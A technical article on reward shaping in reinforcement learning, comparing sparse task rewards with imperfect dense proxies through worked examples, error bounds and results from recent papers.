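# Reward shaping with an imperfect dense proxy: learning speed, final performance and the trade-off with sparse rewards

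## Sparse rewards, dense proxies and how a proxy enters training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a number called the reward. For many tasks, the obvious rule for setting this number rewards only success, giving 1 if a robot arm has lifted a block and 0 if it has not. But an untrained program hardly ever lifts the block, so almost every early attempt earns 0 and gives the program nothing to learn from. Designers often respond by also rewarding apparent progress, such as each centimetre the gripper moves closer to the block. This usually speeds up learning. But a progress reward relies on an estimate (of where the block is, or of what counts as getting closer), and a program that becomes very good at maximising a slightly wrong reward can end up behaving wrongly too.

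### States, policies and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. Training changes the agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards marked down:

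G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts for about a third of the same reward now (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At γ = 1, delayed rewards count in full, which is fine as long as episodes end. The value function V^π(s) is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows π. The best policy, π*, has the highest possible value, V*(s).

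An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, not each reward by itself, and even experts can overlook this. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing reward functions and found that they typically judged each state-action pair separately, by how good the action looked in that state. Rewards that look sensible individually can still add up to a total that favours the wrong behaviour.

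### What makes a reward sparse or dense

A sparse task reward is zero unless the agent completes the task or a large part of it. Booth and colleagues note that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success often has to be sparse, because that measure may be a yes or no. A dense proxy gives feedback even when the agent has not succeeded, based on an imperfect estimate of progress.

Robotics benchmarks commonly come with both a success signal and a hand-written dense formula. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automatic reward design, uses the two as its baselines. The success signal is 1 or 0. The dense formulas for ManiSkill, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, typically combine distance terms with a bonus for success, while those for HumanoidBench, a suite for simulated humanoid robots, have separate terms for tracking an object, keeping balance and nearing the goal. Such formulas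 take effort to write. According to *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), a paper on robot manipulation, they also generally need physical measurements such as an object's position or distance, and even an expert's formula may lead to a suboptimal policy.

A sparse reward can be nonzero at most steps. In the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, a standard simulated task, a robot arm must bring its gripper to a randomly chosen point. The sparse version gives −1 at every step until the gripper is within 5 cm of the target, and 0 while it is there. The dense version gives minus the distance to the target. The sparse reward is therefore the same everywhere outside the target zone and doesn't indicate which way to move. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) handles such cases by counting only the transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, whatever its value.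 Reward density is the share of all possible transitions that do so, and a task has sparse rewards when that share is positive but far below 1.

They set no threshold, and they warn against treating density as a measure of difficulty. Their counterexample is a small map with 101 possible transitions, three of which lead to the goal, for a density of about 0.030. Blocking up to four unrewarded transitions raises the density slightly, but an agent that moves at random then reaches the goal less often.

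*Reach* runs in a simulator, which provides the exact positions of the gripper and the target. Its dense version is therefore an oracle reward, which uses the same dense formula as a proxy but computes it from the true state instead of an estimate. This is possible only in a controlled experiment, since a physical robot would have to get the target's position from a camera or some other sensor. The proxy error is the difference, at one step, between the proxy and the reward it stands in for. An oracle reward removes measurement errors but doesn't correct a poorly chosen formula.

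The dense version of *Reach* has per-step density, meaning a reward at every time step. Researchers who train language models often use "dense" to mean partial credit, which is one graded score for an unfinished or partly correct attempt. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to plan trips. The model repeatedly calls search tools for transport, accommodation and so on, then writes an itinerary, and the reward depends on the itinerary. Their sparse reward is 1 if the plan meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Their dense reward adds up sub-scores, including the fraction of checks that the plan passes, so a plan that breaks the budget but gets the rest right still earns some reward. The model receives this dense reward once, at the end, and it contains no information about which tool calls helped.

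*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) uses "dense" in the same sense. The model must restore the order of a document, and the dense reward gives credit for a partly correct order, while the sparse one requires an exact match. *ERA* (2025), which trains vision-language models to act in simulated environments, is closer to the robotics sense, with rewards during the attempt for reaching subgoals and for behaviour at individual steps. Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt when neither succeeds, and a per-step reward can also help the learner find the useful action within an attempt.

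### Added, substituted or withdrawn

Reward shaping adds the proxy F to the task reward R, so the agent trains on R + F while the designer still judges the result by R. In reward replacement, the agent trains on F alone. In a handover, the agent starts on F and moves to R during training, either all at once or gradually.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) defines reward shaping as either adding to the original reward or replacing it, and gives a formula for each. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) keeps the name for addition only. The stricter definition is useful because some guarantees hold only while R stays in the training signal. For one family of added terms, potential-based shaping, the policy that is best for R + F is also best for R under stated conditions. Those results no longer apply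 once F replaces R, and as Bahrpeyma points out, any guarantee then needs a separate argument that ties the substitute to the task.

Abboud and Gal describe one such argument, which underlies an earlier method called SORS. SORS learns a dense reward by ranking whole attempts according to their sparse reward, then trains on the learned reward alone. If actions have no random effects, two rewards that put every pair of attempts in the same order have the same best policies. This guarantee no longer holds if the learned reward misorders some pairs.

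Designers can also mix sparse and dense rewards. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a scheme for language models that sets the mix with a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the model receives only the usual single reward at the end of its answer. At α = 1, a dense reward replaces that final reward, and values in between combine the two. The dense reward is the final reward divided among the parts of the answer according to their estimated contributions, so its total is fixed in advance. A proxy that measures something else, such as distance, doesn't have this constraint.

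*Dense2Sparse*, the method in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, is an example of the handover, with training moving from a dense reward to a sparse one. Wu and colleagues also test a handover, which they call a "curriculum", where training starts on the summed sub-scores and ends on the pure success reward. A handover is meant to give the agent the proxy's help while it is still incompetent, and to remove the proxy before the proxy's errors start to matter.

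### Speed, final performance and the two parts of a loss

One reward can be better than another because the agent needs less training to reach a given level of success, or because the policy is better when training ends. Both must be measured with the task reward, since the proxy reward can rise while task success stays flat. For this reason, Bahrpeyma recommends evaluating shaped agents under the task reward throughout training and reporting the shaped return separately.

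A dense reward can speed up learning without improving final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With only −1 per step and +100 on arrival, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward for the direction and size of its moves, but it performed equally well by the end of training, so a comparison that stopped halfway would have favored the dense reward. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards* (2024) reports that agents given a constant negative reward until they reached the goal learned higher-quality policies than agents given dense rewards, and could outperform them even on the dense rewards' own performance measures.

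It helps to split the loss. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π as the task reward counts it. Let π* be the best policy for the task, π̂ the best policy according to the reward used in training, and π_N the policy that the agent has actually learned after N steps of training. Then

J(π*) − J(π_N) = [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π_N)]

The ceiling, J(π̂), is the true return the agent would reach if it learned perfectly from the reward it is trained on. The first bracket is the loss due to the ceiling, which longer training on the same reward may not remove. The second bracket is the learning shortfall, which more training or a better algorithm can shrink. If the agent trains on the task reward itself, the first bracket is zero and the whole loss is learning shortfall.

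The two parts of the loss trade off against each other, as in this invented example. Suppose the best policy succeeds every time. When the training budget runs out, an agent trained on the sparse reward has reached 40%, so it loses 60 points, all to shortfall. An agent trained on a dense proxy has a ceiling of 90% and has reached 85%, so it loses only 15 points, ten to the ceiling and five to shortfall. With ten times the budget, the sparse agent might reach 97%, while the proxy agent would still be at about 90%.

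"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a half-trained policy can happen to do better at the task than the policy that scores highest on the proxy. The shortfall is then negative, and further training makes the agent worse at the task.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) splits the loss in a related way, into regret, which arises because the agent has not fully solved the altered problem, and bias, which arises because the altered problem differs from the original. The method gives the agent a heuristic, which is a guess at the best value of each state, and sets a weight λ. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original problem. A smaller λ shortens the stretch of future the agent has to learn about and makes it rely more on the heuristic.

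A chain of ten cells illustrates the bias. When the guess came from the value function of a policy that moves at random, the agent could match the best policy's return with λ at 0.5 or below. When it came from a shortsighted policy, the agent failed to find the best policy at λ = 0.5 and was sure to find it only as λ approached 1. The random policy earned less from the starting cell than the shortsighted one, but its values followed the same trend along the chain as the true best values. So a guess can be much too large or too small without doing harm, provided the errors don't change which policy ranks first.

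### A corridor with a misplaced goal

A corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, is small enough to work these quantities out by hand. The agent starts in cell 0. An episode lasts 50 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell left or right, or stays put. Moves never fail. The sparse task reward is 1 if the agent is in cell 10 when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise. Since every episode ends, γ can be 1.

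To speed up learning, the designer installs a camera to locate the goal, but the camera is miscalibrated and places the goal at cell 9. The dense proxy reward at each step is therefore −|s − 9|/10, where s is the agent's cell. The oracle reward uses the goal's true position, cell 10, and is −|s − 10|/10. *Reach* is much the same problem in three dimensions, and its default episode length is also 50 steps.

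| Cell s | Task reward if the episode ends here | Dense proxy, per step | Oracle reward, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The proxy reward differs from the oracle reward by 0.1 in every cell. It is too high in cells 0 to 9 and too low in cell 10.

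## Why sparse rewards are slow and when a dense proxy is faster

A sparse reward can slow learning in two ways. The agent may succeed so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from, which is the exploration problem. Or it may succeed fairly often but be unable to tell which actions were responsible, which is the credit assignment problem. Partial credit mainly helps with exploration, while a reward at each step can help with both.

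### Finding a first success

Suppose a lock has N switches, each with two settings, and opens only if all of them are right. A random attempt opens it with probability 2^−N. For N = 20, that is 1 in 1,048,576, so random guessing takes about a million attempts on average.

Now suppose the lock clicks after each right choice, and an attempt ends at the first wrong one. Each switch has only two settings, so a wrong choice reveals the right one, and every failed attempt settles at least one more switch. The agent needs at most 21 attempts, and 11 on average. A 21st switch would double the million but add only half an attempt to the average.

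This example favours the dense reward because the clicks are never wrong, but it would still be faster with a lot of random error. If each click were independently wrong a tenth of the time, an agent could take nine readings of each switch, go with the majority, and still get all 20 right about 98% of the time. But if the error is consistent, so that the click for one switch always favours the wrong setting, an agent that relies only on clicks will never open the lock.

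The same arithmetic affects the group-based methods now common for training language models, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient (no direction in which to adjust the model).

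With a success rate of 0.001, a group of eight attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, of containing at least one success, so more than 99% of groups provide no learning signal. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed, since an even chance of seeing one success takes 693 attempts however they are grouped. Once the success rate reaches 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain a success, so learning that was barely noticeable can become fast. A partial-credit score can provide a gradient much earlier, as long as the failed attempts in a group differ in their scores, because eight identical partial scores are as uninformative as eight zeros.

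### Working out which action mattered

Suppose instead that only three of the 20 switches affect the lock. Random attempts now succeed one time in eight, so exploration is easy. But a single success doesn't reveal which three switches matter, so the agent has to compare several. An irrelevant switch has the same setting in all of k successes with probability 2^−(k−1), so after ten successes, or about 80 attempts, probably none of the 17 irrelevant switches still looks relevant. The agent needs to know which switches matter if the starting state varies or chance affects the outcome. Otherwise, it can just repeat its first successful combination.

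The corridor from the previous section is also mostly a credit assignment problem. An agent that moves at random ends up in cell 10 in about 5% of episodes (if moves into a wall leave it where it is). But each successful episode contains 50 moves, many in the wrong direction, and the sparse reward gives all 50 the same credit.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models a long process with a sparse reward as a chain of H stages with a single pass-or-fail inspection at the end. Each stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work, so only a fraction η of the signal survives each stage. The information in the final result about stage t therefore shrinks as η^(H−t), and the number of samples needed to judge that stage grows exponentially with its distance from the end.

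One of Emadi's examples is a 50-stage semiconductor line with 10,000 test wafers. At η = 0.85, the final test is informative about roughly the last 47 stages, so the line needs at least one intermediate check. At η = 0.90, it is informative about the last 72 stages, so the final test is enough. Running many attempts from the same point adds limited information because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between pairs, any number of attempts gives at most as much information as ten independent ones.

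### When a proxy provably speeds up learning

A guarantee that a proxy leaves the best policy unchanged is not a guarantee that it helps, as Bahrpeyma points out. Theory about the benefit is thinner. An early attempt came from Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets accurate feedback. A task has reward horizon H if two conditions hold:

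- From any state that the best policy visits, solving the task for just the next H steps gives the right next action, up to a small chance of error.
- The noise in the returns is not too large compared with the gap between the best H-step plan and its rivals.

They then built a simple algorithm around this idea. In each new state, it tries every H-step plan equally often, adopts the first action of the best plan, and moves on. Its learning time grows exponentially with H and less than quadratically with the number of states that matter for a near-optimal policy, but doesn't depend on the total number of states. In the 20-switch lock, H is 20 at the first switch, so there are 2²⁰ plans to try, while adding clicks reduces H to 1 and the number of plans to two.

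Quick feedback shortens the horizon only if it favours the right action. In the corridor, an agent that looks one step ahead using the dense proxy chooses a good move in cells 0 to 8, but in cell 9 it wrongly stays put.

Laud and DeJong tested the effect of reward delay on a simulated two-legged walker that learned with Q-learning and took about 30 actions per episode. They kept a shaping reward that already worked well and varied only how often the agent received it, giving the average over the last 1, 5 or 15 actions.

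| Extra reward | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Prompt feedback made learning five times faster than no shaping. Waiting 15 times as long for the reward roughly tripled the training time, which is far less than exponential growth. Exponential growth applies to an algorithm that tries every plan, which Q-learning doesn't do. A later, related measure fits practical algorithms better. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) reports that its "effective horizon" accurately captured how much shaping changed the amount of experience that standard deep-learning agents needed.

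A proxy can also save time by ruling out places to look. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from a guess Ṽ(s) at the best achievable value of each state. (The method of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, described earlier, uses such a guess to shorten the horizon, whereas this one uses it to shrink the search.) Their condition on the guess is that, for some known factor β ≥ 1,

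V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s.

The guess Ṽ may be badly off, but βṼ must be an upper bound on each state's value. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a maze where the best route is worth 1, and the guess for the first cell on the left is 0.3. With β = 2, going left can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent can soon abandon the whole left half. With β = 4, the limit is 1.2, so the agent can no longer use the guess to rule out going left.

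Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, which explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. The modified version scales the bonus by Ṽ and clips every value estimate at βṼ. They prove that the main term in the total reward lost during learning then depends on the number of states that can't be ruled out using the guess, which may be far smaller than the total number of states.

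In small mazes, the full method lost less reward during learning than plain UCBVI. The gain was larger in a double corridor, where half the states were irrelevant, than in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values hurt performance, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

This is good evidence that a rough guess can be useful, but it covers a favorable case. Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by multiplying each true value by a random factor, and a real designer doesn't have the true values. The algorithm also uses the guess only to direct exploration and limit its estimates, and never adds it to the reward, so the result doesn't carry over to an ordinary learner with a proxy added to its reward.

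### Why a more accurate reward can teach more slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a more accurate reward is not always a better one to train on. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences between answers) scores the outputs of a language model. The reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Its reward variance measures how much its scores vary across the answers that the language model is currently likely to give.

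Accuracy depends only on the ranking, and the learner also needs the scores to be spread out. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. Even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, training can be arbitrarily slow if the scores are nearly the same for every answer the policy is likely to produce. Training can also be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided it gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

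A sparse success reward measures success exactly, but when success is rare, it barely distinguishes between the learner's attempts. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

Razin and colleagues also prove that no reward model is best for every learner, because variance depends on the learner as well as on the reward model. Their proofs of this result and the one on accuracy assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. All of their proofs assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates.

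Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and an existing high-quality reward model as the "ground truth". They trained five proxies on the ground truth's judgments, varying the share of training prompts whose answer pairs came from Pythia itself. They also made a copy of the ground truth that ranked answers the same way but with smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its variance by 100.

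| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward was perfectly accurate, but it raised the ground truth score much more slowly than less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the ground truth itself. After one pass, the gain in ground truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The negative sign deserves little weight because the comparison covers only a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers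 flattened on purpose. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance alone was not enough either. In a second set of experiments with publicly available reward models, training on the model with the highest variance for every learner raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the ground truth score did not rise to match.

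The early lead didn't last with longer training. The ground truth reward levelled off sooner when training on a proxy than when training on the ground truth, and it could even fall. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) finds a similar pattern in a model simple enough to solve with equations. A learner makes 13 decisions per episode and updates only if at least n are right. Lowering n sped up early learning because the learner met the requirement more often, but it reduced final accuracy because it also rewarded some wrong decisions.

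### Whether feedback on every step is necessary

The case for per-step rewards depends partly on how the agent gets its data. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. They prove that learning from only the total reward of each attempt is no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps H.

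The method behind the proof is simple. Find the per-step reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares. Use it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then run any algorithm that expects them. With n recorded attempts, the error in the estimated return of a policy is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures coverage. To find C, compare how often the policy takes each action in each state with how often the recorded data does so, and take the largest ratio. Jia and colleagues assume that C is bounded, for every policy the algorithm might choose in the basic version of the result. They also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates.

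C concerns only single state-action pairs, whereas earlier reasoning suggested that the data would have to cover whole attempts, which is far more demanding. Suppose the 20-switch lock gave a reward of 1/20 for each right switch, and the data came from random choices. The best policy always picks the right setting, while random choices are right half the time, so C = 2. For the full sequence of 20 right choices, the ratio is 2²⁰.

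But the original lock gives a reward only when all 20 switches are right, so the state has to record whether every earlier choice was right. Random data reaches the winning state and action once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, which makes C about a million. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful when C is this large. Assuming good coverage here means assuming that the exploration problem has already been solved.

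Language models raise a similar difficulty. When each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, the state is all of the text so far. Jia and colleagues note that state coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts. Emadi makes the related point that the equivalence doesn't apply to the long chains in *The Critical Horizon* because the coverage number grows exponentially with their length.

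Polynomial factors can also be large. Keeping the error bound fixed as H grows requires data in proportion to H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 takes 1,000 times as much data. This is an upper bound, and a real task may need much less. Still, a result that separates polynomial from exponential growth doesn't show whether step rewards would cut the cost of training by a factor of ten.

The same three researchers and Fan Chen studied exploration in a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Their algorithm gathers its own data and receives only total rewards. It needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ times a measure of how hard the environment is to cover. This is at most about H times the number needed by a comparable method that receives every step's reward. The algorithm relies on an optimisation that they acknowledge is computationally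 inefficient, although a simpler version works when actions have no random effects.

They also found a two-step task where step rewards are indispensable, even though the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with only the total reward, where d is the number of dimensions in the reward function. So even a short task can be slow to learn from a sparse reward, and whether totals are enough depends on the structure of the rewards as well as on coverage.

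### Recent comparisons

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of the effect of the starting success rate. The paper trains a video generator to solve puzzles by producing a video of the solution. The generator must draw a path to the goal in Maze, connect pairs of coloured points without crossings in FlowFree, and push boxes onto targets in Sokoban. The sparse reward is 1 for a fully correct video, while the dense reward gives partial credit for the finished video. In FlowFree, for example, the dense reward combines scores for valid paths, unchanged endpoints, connected colours and a filled grid.

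| Puzzle | Success before reinforcement learning | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | little useful signal (no figure) | 6.1% |

On Maze, the sparse and dense rewards did equally well, since a gap of seven mazes in a test set of 1,000 is within the noise. On FlowFree, the sparse reward did not raise the success rate in 1,000 training steps, while the dense reward more than tripled it.

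Zhu and colleagues say this happens because successes are rare within a group of attempts. They are probably right, but the average success rate doesn't quite prove it. They used groups of 16, so if every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4% success rate, about a third of the groups would contain a success. The explanation works better if most of the successes came from a few easy puzzles and the rest had almost none.

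The crystal-turning agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* is more like Maze. As mentioned earlier, it learned more slowly with a sparse reward but ended up equally good. Its dense reward at step t was

100 × (d_(t−1) − d_t) / (d_0 × √t),

where d_t is the remaining angle to the nearest target and d_0 the angle at the start. Dividing by √t makes early progress worth more. The agent trained in simulation, which supplies the exact angle, so this was an oracle reward and the dense side had no measurement error to overcome. The task was also fairly forgiving, with 50 steps to get within five degrees of a target and, for cubic crystals, several equivalent targets to choose from. An agent in that position can plausibly find its first successes without a dense reward to guide it.

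Dense rewards helped even less in a comparison on planning problems. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a common training algorithm, to train agents on nine kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition, including stacking blocks and delivering goods. They varied only the training signal.

| Training signal | Problems solved |
|---|---|
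| Potential-based shaping | 41.6% |
| Number of sub-goals met, paid at the end | 40.4% |
| Change in the number of sub-goals met, paid at each step | 39.5% |
| Reward only for beating the best count so far | 32.6% |
| Change relative to the current count | 28.1% |

Rewarding the final count and rewarding each change in the count gave nearly the same results. If delayed rewards are not discounted, the changes add up to the final count minus the starting count, so both rewards rank any two attempts at a problem the same way. They differ only in timing, and earlier rewards gave no benefit in this setting. The end-of-attempt reward was also not fully sparse, since it gave partial credit for sub-goals. The study therefore shows little benefit from per-step rewards when partial credit is already given, and is weaker evidence about a reward given only for a complete solution.

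Some differences are larger than the averages show. On stacking blocks, agents trained with potential-based shaping solved 70.2% of problems, compared with 62.9% for agents rewarded only at the end. Each figure is an average of only three runs on the problems the agents trained on, and Shuhailo and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to other methods or kinds of problem.

The worst reward in the table was dense at every step. It divides each change in the sub-goal count by the current count, so an agent earns 1 for going from one sub-goal to two but loses only 0.5 for going back. An agent could therefore gain reward by undoing its work and doing it again. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby and Zhou, 2022) similarly found that, in small test environments, rewards that were nonzero in every state helped only if the designer had chosen them carefully.

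## How small errors at each step limit the best reachable policy

The worst reward in that planning study had a loophole that an agent could use repeatedly. Even without a loophole, small errors at every step can make a proxy misleading. If no single error exceeds some number ε, there is a limit to how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one.

### From error per step to lost return

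Let r be the reward that the proxy stands in for, and r̂ the proxy. Suppose that, for every state s and action a,

|r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ ε.

J(π) is the expected return of a policy π under r, and Ĵ(π) is its expected return under the proxy. As before, π* is the best policy under r, and π̂ is the best policy under the proxy.

Take a single policy first. The proxy can be off by ε at the first step, by γε at the second after discounting, and so on, so

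|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Now compare the two policies. Adding and subtracting their proxy returns gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The outer brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ), by the previous step. The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest proxy return of all policies. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

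*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) applies the same argument to agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment, where both the reward and the chance of reaching each next state may be wrong. Over an undiscounted episode of T steps, each policy's return is off by at most εT, so the policy with the best proxy return loses at most 2εT. An agent that falls short of the best proxy return by κ can lose up to κ more.

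The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose an agent chooses once between two loops and then goes round the chosen loop forever, with ε = 0.1:

| | True reward per step | Proxy error | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Loop B | 0 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

The agent picks loop B and loses 0.19 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted loss is 19, and the bound is 20. As the true gap between the loops approaches 0.2, the loss approaches the bound. Above 0.2, the proxy ranks the loops correctly and the loss is zero.

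This worst case is unusual because it needs errors of full size and opposite sign at every step. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound on the return of a single policy in 525 simulated set-ups, with errors in both the reward and the predicted movement. The bound held every time, and the median gap in return was about 1.5% of what the bound allowed. In the most extreme cases, however, the gap was within about 0.1% of the bound, so a designer can't assume it will be much smaller than the bound.

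The same reasoning can guarantee an improvement. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extract a reward for every token from a language model trained on demonstrations, then train the model further on that reward. They prove that if an update raises the proxy return by m, it raises the true return by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the maximum error per token. For a 500-token answer with ε = 0.01, the proxy return must rise by more than 10 to guarantee any true improvement.

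### The corridor with the proxy alone

In the corridor with the misplaced goal, the proxy is off by 0.1 in every cell, so the bound on the loss over 50 steps is 2 × 0.1 × 50 = 10. Counting the reward for the cell where each move ends, the two relevant policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Proxy return | Oracle return | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to cell 9 and stay | −3.6 | −8.6 | 0% |
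| Walk to cell 10 and stay | −7.7 | −4.5 | 100% |

Under reward replacement, the best policy moves to cell 9 and stays there. Its first nine moves match those of the oracle's best policy. It then loses 0.1 at each of the remaining 41 steps, for a total of 4.1, which is less than half the bound.

This agent fails the task every time, even though its return by the oracle's measure is 91% of the way from −50, the return for standing still in cell 0, to −4.5, the best possible. A small loss in the dense return can mean a total loss in the sparse one if the agent falls short on what the sparse reward requires.

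The bound is too loose to be useful when applied directly to the task reward. At the last step in cell 10, the task reward is 1 and the proxy is −0.1, so ε would be 1.1 and the bound would be 110, but the return can never exceed 1.

### Adding the proxy with a weight

The agent can also train on both rewards together, R + βF, where R is the task reward and β is the weight on the proxy F. When β < 10, the best policy is to wait in cell 9 and step onto cell 10 with the last move, because that step loses 0.1β in proxy reward and gains 1 in task reward. When β > 10, the loss is larger than the gain, so the agent stays in cell 9 and fails the task.

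The limit depends on how long the task and the proxy conflict. If success required standing in cell 10 for the last 20 steps, the agent would lose 2β in reward, and the weight would have to be below 0.5. Waiting until the last moment also requires the agent to know how many steps remain. An agent that doesn't know this and always acts the same way in the same cell has to stand in cell 10 for 41 steps, so the weight has to be below about 0.24.

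In general, write J_R for the task return and J_F for the proxy return. If several policies are best for the task, let π* be the one with the highest proxy return. Adding the proxy leaves the best task performance intact if, for every policy π that does worse at the task,

β × [J_F(π) − J_F(π*)] < J_R(π*) − J_R(π).

A policy that neglects the task must gain less in weighted proxy reward than it gives up in task reward. In the corridor, the failing policy that gains the most proxy return gains 0.1 and gives up 1 in task return, so the proxy weight must be below 10.

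A designer who doesn't know the policies in advance can use a cruder rule, which caps the proxy's weight at the value of success divided by the whole range of possible proxy returns. The corridor's proxy returns run from −45 to −3.6, so this rule allows a weight of only about 0.024. That weight is safe, but it is about 400 times smaller than necessary and may be too small to guide the agent.

The condition on β only keeps the best reachable policy from getting worse. An agent that has settled in cell 9 still has to discover that moving on at the last step earns more reward.

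### What "accumulates" means

*Dense2Sparse*, the robot method introduced earlier, rests on the idea that the "accumulated error of each step" lowers the best performance a policy can reach. In the derivation above, the proxy is a fixed formula, and its errors add up along an episode. One error does not make the next one worse, and the proxy does not become less accurate as training goes on.

The size of the total is also not what does the harm. Let E(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) be the total error in the return of a policy π. Because the proxy prefers π̂ to π*,

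J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E(π̂) − E(π*).

So the loss depends on how much the total error differs between two policies. In the corridor, a policy that stays on cell 9 accumulates an error of +0.1 per step for 50 steps, or +5. A policy that walks to cell 10 accumulates +0.1 per step for nine steps and −0.1 per step for 41, or −3.2. The difference is 8.2, and the actual loss is 4.1.

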